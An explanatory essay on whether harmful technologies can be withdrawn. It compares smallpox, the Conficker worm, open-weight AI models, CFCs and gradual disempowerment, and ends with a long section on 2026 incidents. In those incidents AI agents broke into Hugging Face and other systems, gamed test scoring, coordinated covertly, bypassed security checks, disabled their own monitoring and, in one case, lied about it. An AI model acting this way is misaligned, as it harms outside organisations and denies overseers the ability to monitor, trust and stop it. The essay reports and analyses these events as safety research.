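*Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* calculates that the threshold rises with *R*, to 90% at *R* = 10 and 95% at *R* = 20. Imperfect protection raises it further. If a vaccine protects 90% of those who receive it, health workers must vaccinate 89% of people when *R* is 5, and vaccinating everybody would not be enough when *R* is 20.

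Estimating *R* is difficult. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) compares two analyses of the 1967 smallpox outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria. One gave an *R* of 1.1 and the other 6.9, mainly because the first did not account for people who were already immune. The corresponding thresholds are 9% and 86%.

### Why smallpox ended and Conficker did not

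In the 1950s about 50 million people a year caught smallpox, according to *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

India reached 80% vaccination coverage against smallpox in 1973 and still had 88,114 cases that year. Pennington (2021), in *Herd immunity*, therefore disputes the common explanation that smallpox was eradicated because vaccination passed the herd immunity threshold. *Protecting the Herd* gives that explanation, with a threshold of 80%, calculated from an *R* of 4.9. The formula for the threshold assumes that everyone is equally likely to catch the disease, but smallpox kept spreading in densely populated places even when most people there had been through a vaccination campaign.

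WHO therefore turned to finding each case, isolating the patient and vaccinating the people nearby. This worked even where far fewer than 80% of people had received the vaccine. One reason is that patients passed on only about 24% of their infections before the rash appeared, according to figures from Nishiura and colleagues. If each patient would otherwise infect six people, perfect isolation from the first sign of the rash reduces that to about 1.4. By the formula, vaccination then has to protect only 30% of people instead of 83%.

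*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists some features of the disease that the method depended on. The rash made cases easy to recognise. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting immunity. The virus infected no animals from which it could return to people, and it could not stay hidden in the body for years.

Conficker had almost none of these weaknesses. A patch was available before the worm appeared, but the worm used few computing resources, so owners seldom noticed it, and it blocked the tools that might have removed it. Neglected machines served as a reservoir for the worm, much as animals do for some diseases.

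A smallpox patient also stops being infectious within weeks, by recovering or dying, whereas an infected computer can keep spreading a worm until someone cleans or discards it. If each infected machine infects one other per month and owners clean their machines after five months, *R* is 5 and the threshold is 80%. If the machines instead stay infected for five years, *R* is 60 and the threshold is over 98%. Slow cleaning makes the spread itself much harder to stop.

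### Stopping the spread, removing the copies, undoing the harm

A recall can stop the spread, remove every copy, or undo the harm. The eradication of smallpox achieved only the first. Governments kept stocks of the virus for research, and in 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. The World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, set a date in 1999 for destroying the remaining stocks, but the date passed and they were not destroyed. WHO inspected the American stock, in Atlanta, in April and May 2026.

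Officials also did not know of every copy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) reported that in July 2014, staff clearing out a cold storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox virus. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow.

Eradication also came too late for those who had already caught the disease. Many had died, and *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* notes that survivors could be blind or disfigured for life.

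The victims of the Morris worm soon had their computers working again, with their files intact, but a copy of the program survives on a disk in a museum. So people can repair most of the harm without removing every copy, and they can stop the spread without first doing either of those things.

The Conficker Working Group left millions of copies of the worm in place but cut most of them off from the person who sent them instructions. That would not work against an AI model whose files other people have, because the model doesn't need instructions from its developer.

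### Why nobody can recall a published AI model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can copy and run it. Unlike a worm, it spreads because people want it and download it. This makes a recall harder, because people who find the model useful have good reason to keep it, while almost everyone with smallpox or Conficker would have been glad to be rid of it.

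A single remaining copy is enough to make any number of new ones. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each is 99.9% likely, independently of the others, to delete it on request. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

In 2023, Meta offered its model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the files on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but others remained available. By contrast, OpenAI was able to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively in April 2025. It did so within days, because the model ran on computers it controlled. If OpenAI had published the model's parameters, it could have offered a better version but could not have made anyone use it.

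Publishing a model is therefore an irreversible loss of control in the strict sense, since neither the developer nor any government can undo it, and it has already happened many times. The loss is small because, although the developer can no longer correct or stop the copies, whoever runs a copy can still switch it off. The model therefore doesn't meet the 2025 definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires a system to be "outside anyone's control". Many developers also accept the loss deliberately. Researchers can study a published model freely, and no company can take it away from the people who rely on it.

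The claim that nobody can recall such a model is empirical, because the disappearance of every copy of a popular model would refute it. But since a copy can be on any disk, including one stored in a drawer, confirming that every copy was gone would be even harder than with smallpox.

### What still limits the copies

A stored model does nothing until someone runs it, and running a large one takes expensive equipment. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, and its files total about 700 gigabytes. The best graphics card for home computers at the time had 32 gigabytes of memory. To run the full model at a useful speed, an operator needs a server with several data-centre chips. Such a server can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes. Someone also has to pay for the electricity and replace parts that fail.

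These needs make a large model easier to find than a worm. Conficker survived on computers that their owners kept running for other purposes, and it used so little capacity that few people noticed. A large model would occupy most of a server, and the server's owner would probably want to know why. It is less clear whether governments could use these needs to stop an AI that had spread across the world, because they would have to act in many countries at once.

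The hardware needed for a given ability is also shrinking quickly. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier on standard tests. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2025), Xiao and colleagues found that the performance open-weight models get from each parameter had doubled about every three and a half months. If that continued, a model with about 56 billion parameters could match a 600-billion-parameter model after one year, and one with about 5 billion could do so after two.

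Both results rest on benchmarks. Epoch AI cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on such tests, so the delay may be longer in practical use. The trend also mostly produces new, smaller models with the same abilities rather than shrinking the models already in circulation, so even a complete recall of one model would not keep its abilities out of reach for long. The most capable open-weight models still need large servers, so hardware remains a real limit for them.

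## CFCs and the withdrawal of a technology that society depends on

Some technologies are hard to withdraw because society has come to depend on them, whether or not they can copy themselves. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people seldom know a technology is harmful while they can still easily change it. When a technology is new, they can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, he wrote, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

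The car, one of the technologies he studied, is an example. A government could easily have restricted cars in 1900, but nobody knew then what the exhaust from millions of them would do to city air. By the time people knew, they had built suburbs that are hard to live in without a car.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which people can never control a harmful technology. Countries cleaned up cars, for example, even after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators who know what smoke does to lungs don't need to understand every new engine. The article adds that late control works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

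The refrigerants known as CFCs are a harder test because they did harm in a way nobody had thought of, and the damage lasts for decades after emissions stop.

### From a safe refrigerant to the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safer refrigerant. Early refrigerators contained gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs are barely toxic, do not burn and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics.

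In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was itself a danger. CFCs would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from most of that light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

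Nobody had yet observed the predicted ozone loss when the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The change was easy because other propellants worked about as well. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foam and solvents, and by the mid-1980s world production was growing again.

In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the spring ozone layer over their station had thinned by about a third. Computer models at the time had predicted a slow loss and no hole. Scientists argued about the cause for two years, but CFCs and similar substances are now firmly established as the main one (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*).

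Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before an aircraft expedition announced the measurements that largely settled the argument. The original treaty only required countries to cut CFC use by about half by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence grew, governments tightened it into a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The negotiators did not have to know the full effects of CFCs in 1987 because they could change the treaty later. This is one way around Collingridge's dilemma, and close to his own advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

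### When the ozone layer will recover

Every country has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. But the gases already in the air break down slowly. A molecule of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, lasts about 52 years on average. If all emissions stopped today, the share remaining after *t* years would be e^(−*t*/52), which is 83% after ten years and 38% after fifty. Emissions also continue because old insulation and landfills still contain the banned chemicals, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

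The United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publish an assessment of ozone depletion every four years. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 edition, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

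The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress because it also depends on the polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica. The 2025 hole was small partly because the vortex was weak, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because the vortex was unusually strong. NOAA (2026) nevertheless reported in November that recovery was on track for later this century. The 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000.

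Recovery could still come later than the 2022 dates. The treaty exempts substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that emissions from this exempted use are delaying recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

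### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

The treaty has also survived cheating. Countries were supposed to end almost all production of CFC-11 by 2010, leaving only leaks from old products. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012.

They could tell this from air measurements alone. Emissions in a year equal the change in the total amount of the gas plus the amount that breaks down. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units and 2 break down each year. If the total falls by only 1, someone must have emitted 1. The amount of CFC-11 was still falling, but only about half as fast as before.

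Finding the source required other methods. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam makers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase to eastern China. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* says that several regions may have contributed. China's government inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and in 2019 global emissions fell back to about their earlier level.

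The lasting damage was probably slight. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* calculated that the extra gas emitted up to that time had hardly affected the ozone layer. But foam releases its gas slowly, so the factories may have made about six times as much CFC-11 as had escaped. Early detection mattered because, if production had declined only gradually over another ten years, recovery would have come about two years later.

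Withdrawing a technology that society depends on may be harder next time. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on a $695 million package for developing countries but not on how to set up new monitoring stations.

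### Why it was possible to withdraw CFCs

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to deal with. The American company DuPont made about a quarter. It had long opposed regulation, but in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the phase-out.

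The harm was measurable. Instruments could record both the thinning ozone and the gases responsible, so governments could check whether their policy was working.

CFCs also could not react to a ban. Companies lobbied and some factories cheated, but the gas itself behaved as it always had, and instruments could still detect it.

Substitutes probably mattered most in the withdrawal of CFCs, because society depended on refrigeration and CFCs were only one way of providing it. Manufacturers switched first to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which do none. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which raised the same dilemma again. In 2016, governments agreed to reduce them too, under the treaty they had used for CFCs. That agreement should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

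Replacing one AI model with another is like replacing CFCs with HFCs in refrigerators. Giving up AI altogether is more like giving up refrigeration. People would have to do the work instead, and the number who still can may shrink. Suppose that 5% of those who can do a job without AI retire each year and nobody trains to replace them. After ten years 60% remain, and after thirty years 21%.

### Gradual disempowerment

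The CFC phase-out worked because the governments and voters who wanted it still had the power to carry it out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a form of dependence that would take this power away. No AI has to rebel, and there need not be any sudden jump in capability. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will.
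2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, both influences weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
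5. The institutions affect each other, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

Most people can buy coffee because someone will pay for their work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other jobs. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would move to. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may then lose business to one that does not. People will also have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, so there could be fewer people able to do the work in its place.

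The argument about culture is less familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as spreading from person to person. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but one that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and now a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

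States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even rulers who cared little about their subjects had a reason to educate them and keep some of their goodwill. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Early signs could be misleading, as in a simplified model in the paper where wages rise as automation advances, then collapse shortly before it is complete. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, since the clearest evidence of harm would come when people had the least power to respond.

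The paper calls the loss "effectively irreversible". At first, though, people could still undo it by switching the systems off and accepting lower output. It would become strictly irreversible only if people had lost every means of forcing a change, or could not survive the shutdown.

### Which of the steps could turn out to be false

| Step | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institutions broadly serve people | Empirical, though "broadly" is vague | Institutions that persistently ignore most people while depending on them |
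| 2. Dependence on people is part of the reason | Empirical | States that need their citizens little and serve them just as well |
| 3. Less dependence weakens human influence | Empirical | Heavy automation with no loss of influence |
| 4. AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | Empirical | AI-run firms that do no more harm than others under the same incentives |
| 5. Failures spread between institutions | Empirical | Governments that reliably restrain AI-rich companies |
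| 6. Enough drift leaves people powerless | Largely definitional | Nothing, if "enough" means that institutions no longer respond to people |

The sixth step is hard to dispute only because it is such a weak claim. Whether the drift will go that far and whether it would be permanent are empirical questions.

Kulveit and colleagues say that the role of dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen institutions without it. Oil states come fairly close, since their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil does not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The record gives the second and third steps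 some support, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state needs its citizens' taxes less. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, so a fully automated state would test institutions more severely.

### Objections

Katja Grace points out that people do not generally lose power by owning superior software. Shareholders still own a company that runs on AI, and citizens can still vote out a government that uses it. If people also had faithful AI advisers, the advisers could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise.

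Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough. The systems' work may be too fast and complex for owners to supervise, and owners who slow down to check it may lose to competitors who don't. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing laws and public opinion. This makes the loss of control plausible but not inevitable, because a government that wanted to keep people in certain roles could require every company by law to do so. The argument therefore requires that companies capture governments or that governments fear falling behind each other. Ownership also protects only owners, and people who work for a living would lose their bargaining power first.

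*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because AI development needs chip factories, power stations and courts that enforce contracts, and institutions that stopped working for people might also stop providing these. Such a breakdown could give people a chance to regain influence, but it could also leave them worse off.

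### How far institutions depend on AI in 2026

Attempts to withdraw a technology are better evidence of whether a society depends on it than how widely it is used. Two ministries may both use AI every day, yet one may be able to drop it within a week while the other may be unable to process a single claim without it.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released a successor. Many users protested, including some who thought of the model as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, so users' attachment had delayed the withdrawal by about six months.

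Also in February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. The phase-out period suggests that some agencies could not stop using the models immediately. But they could switch to other companies' models, so the order did not test whether they could manage without AI.

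Workers' share of income is a broader but less direct indicator, which should fall if the economy needs people much less. Kulveit and colleagues describe this share as remarkably stable for over a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that decline came before companies used AI widely, so AI cannot be the main cause.

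A planned outage would test dependence more directly. A hospital or tax office could work for a week without AI and record which tasks its staff could no longer do.

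## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how control was regained

Unlike CFCs, AI agents can respond to people who try to stop them. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems that their developers had never meant them to reach. People stopped the largest of these intrusions, and the known damage was limited. How reassuring that is depends on what stopped the agents and whether they tried to avoid being stopped.

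### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed testing how well its models could break into software. One test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and the task of using that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most of those that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards off.

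Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

The agents could discuss them because they had found a way to leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could only help the others.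 One agent received approval for such an experiment on condition that it accept "permadeath".

On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's own servers, and by the afternoon about 700 were taking part in the attack. Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

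OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an extreme effort to find solutions to the test. METR found a somewhat different motive. It had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they did not submit them because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

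Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

### Who stopped the agents

OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a previous message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

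The agents' activity then crashed the package store on 4 July. The next day investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. These repairs did not address the behaviour that had caused the damage, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why the communication between agents mattered.

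Most of the attack on Hugging Face ended for reasons nobody has explained. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process killed them but does not know what it was.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-based monitoring had detected the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents they were dealing with. To reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, they first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. They then used an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

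When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of computers there. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of these credentials and had already replaced them.

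OpenAI shut down the research model and its close relatives by 23 July, apart from one version that it overlooked until 29 July.

How long control was absent depends on whose control one means and when one starts counting:

| What people did not control | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's servers | 11 to 13 July | About 2 days |
| The agents' internet access after the rebuild | 8 to 20 July | 12 days |
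| The same, from the first unintended access through the package store | 26 May to 20 July | 55 days, with a short break in early July |

OpenAI could have switched off the agents at any point in those 55 days, because they ran on computers it controlled, but it did not realize that it needed to. In that sense it was not in control of the agents, just as a driver who has fallen asleep is not in control of a car even though the brakes still work.

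The near misses with nuclear weapons raised the question of whether whatever prevented disaster was there for that purpose. Hugging Face's monitoring and the 19 July alert were, but as far as anyone knows, the sudden stop on 12 July was not intended to prevent harm.

### What people could restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by whether people can reverse them. R0 covers actions that only read information. R1 covers changes that people can undo exactly, and R2 covers changes that they can repair apart from a limited difference they are willing to accept. Destructive changes within a closed system fall into R3 by default. R4 covers disclosures to outsiders and any action the system does not recognise.

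Exact restoration has three conditions:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. The person or program responsible can put that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Backups can satisfy the first condition, and access rights can satisfy the second. No later action can satisfy the third, so a public message stays in R4 even after it is deleted.

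The classes are meant for single actions before an agent takes them, so applying them to a whole incident takes some judgement. For July, a reasonable sorting is:

| Effect | Response | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts that agents created at OpenAI | OpenAI removed them | R1 |
| Compromised machines at both companies | The companies rebuilt them | R1 or R2 |
| Stolen Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face replaced them | R4 as a disclosure, R2 in effect |
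| Private code and data that agents copied out | None can take back what others have seen | R4 |

The theft of the credentials can't be undone, but changing them makes the stolen copies useless, which can prevent most of the harm. There is no similar way to make exposed private data useless. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied some private test data into public datasets, where others could have seen it.

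Even the reversible part of a clean-up is hard to complete. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. Restoration also gets harder the longer an intrusion goes unnoticed, because people build more legitimate work on top of it. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a file from a copy saved before an agent changed it also erased work that someone else had added later.

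The classification is still a draft. It covers 536 tools that agents can use. Of these, 203 do more than read, and the draft places 115 of those in R4. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 came out in a higher class. People can evidently disagree about what counts as undone even with a written definition.

### Medicare, Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's monitoring

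In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For at least two months, the government could not decide for itself what needed checking or repairing. Fixing the portal does not recover any records already taken, so late notice matters most when the harm is irreversible.

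Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so they did not have to escape first. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Removing such a package prevents further downloads but does not remove it from computers that already have it, so the upload belongs in R4.

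In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Staff can switch a monitor back on, but they cannot recover what it would have recorded while it was off. These cases are also worrying because OpenAI relies on monitoring to know when to intervene.

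On Apollo's scale, all of these incidents look like deviations in severity, since nothing known about them suggests damage anywhere near that of its imagined scenarios. But the July incident was more persistent than a typical deviation, which shows that severity and persistence don't always match. People could contain it with ordinary methods once they understood it, but their first attempt failed within days.

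### Two expert assessments that came too early

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability. Neither assessment covers the incidents of 2026, because the February report came out before all of them and the October review, though published after most of them, assessed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025.

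The review mainly criticised those studies for using artificial settings, because results from them might not carry over to the real world. That criticism applies much less to what happened in July. The agents attacked real companies, and as METR understands it, nobody had built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

The incident is therefore strong evidence of *reward hacking*, getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. The review had rated this only weakly plausible, partly because nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The evidence from July counts against self-preservation, another of the eight properties in the review, because some agents gave up their own runs to help others. The incident tells us little about whether a model could copy itself to new computers and survive there. The review called the evidence on that question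 speculative because the two studies it cited disagreed.

Whether the July incident contradicts the February judgement depends on how loss of control is defined. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition it does not, because regaining control was neither extremely costly nor impossible at OpenAI or Hugging Face. The incident does fit the October review's definition, which is that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, although the review analyses only systems that seek power.

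### Did recovery work, or did the agents let it?

On a confident reading of these incidents, recovery worked every time. Hundreds of cooperating agents got into two companies' systems, and people removed them without special technology, by revoking passwords, rebuilding machines and switching off a model. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

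It is too generous to say that people regained control every time, because agents were back within days of OpenAI's first clean-up. The count also leaves out any incident that nobody has noticed, in which people would not have regained control. Even if people fully regained control in all eight incidents described above, the failure rate could still be as high as 31% per incident, at 95% confidence, by the arithmetic used for nuclear false alarms.

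A worrying interpretation is that people regained control because the agents were not trying to stop them. METR found only rare, weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to hide from people. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. An intruder determined to stay would have expected to lose access and prepared for it.

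The agents' own restraint also limited the damage. One held a key that could have restarted or deleted machines at Hugging Face and declined, on ethical grounds, to use it that way. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to get data. If harm was low partly because of the agents' restraint, then it is weaker evidence that people could have prevented worse.

Still, the agents concealed some of what they did. They often worked around automated security checks, and one disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified commands or results. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests developed to fool the scoring program, but the same skill could help an agent mislead an investigator. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and says it cannot rule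 out having missed worse cases.

Both readings fit what happened in July, but they lead to different predictions about agents with similar abilities that do try to keep people from regaining control. Two kinds of experiment could help decide between them.

One test is a recovery drill in a sealed copy of a company's network. Researchers would give two groups of agents the same access and instruct only one group to keep it as long as possible. If responders removed both groups about equally fast, that would strongly support the confident reading. If they needed much longer to remove the resisting group, or never did, we could learn little about harder cases from the July recovery.

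The drill would show what agents can achieve by resisting, but not whether they would resist without instructions. To test this, researchers could let agents working on a long task discover that someone is about to shut them down, and watch whether they create hidden accounts or extra copies of themselves. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigations should establish whether agents would have gone further under other circumstances, but its work on the July incident did not cover that question. OpenAI has since encrypted the research model and closed it to its own researchers, which makes the model safer but also prevents anyone from running such an experiment on it.

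One existing result supports the more worried view, at least on detection, which has to happen before people can begin to recover from an attack. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, half of the attacks escaped the monitoring in all ten trials, and it caught only eight every time.

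OpenAI has called the July incident a "warning shot". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators also calls it a warning shot and says it might be the last one.

### Emergency shutdown after July

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who respond cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. In June, before this rule, responders confirmed that agents were using an improvised message board, but the test kept running. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it.

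In July, half an hour would have been soon enough, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But this is a fairly easy test, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch.

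The rule also has to work despite false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms. Staff who have dismissed 19 of them may not look closely at the next alarm.

OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once, and a system that ends tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. According to Axios, the eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Shutdown would no longer have to wait for a person, but it would depend entirely on the kind of monitoring that OpenAI's agents had weakened in the two cases the company described in October.

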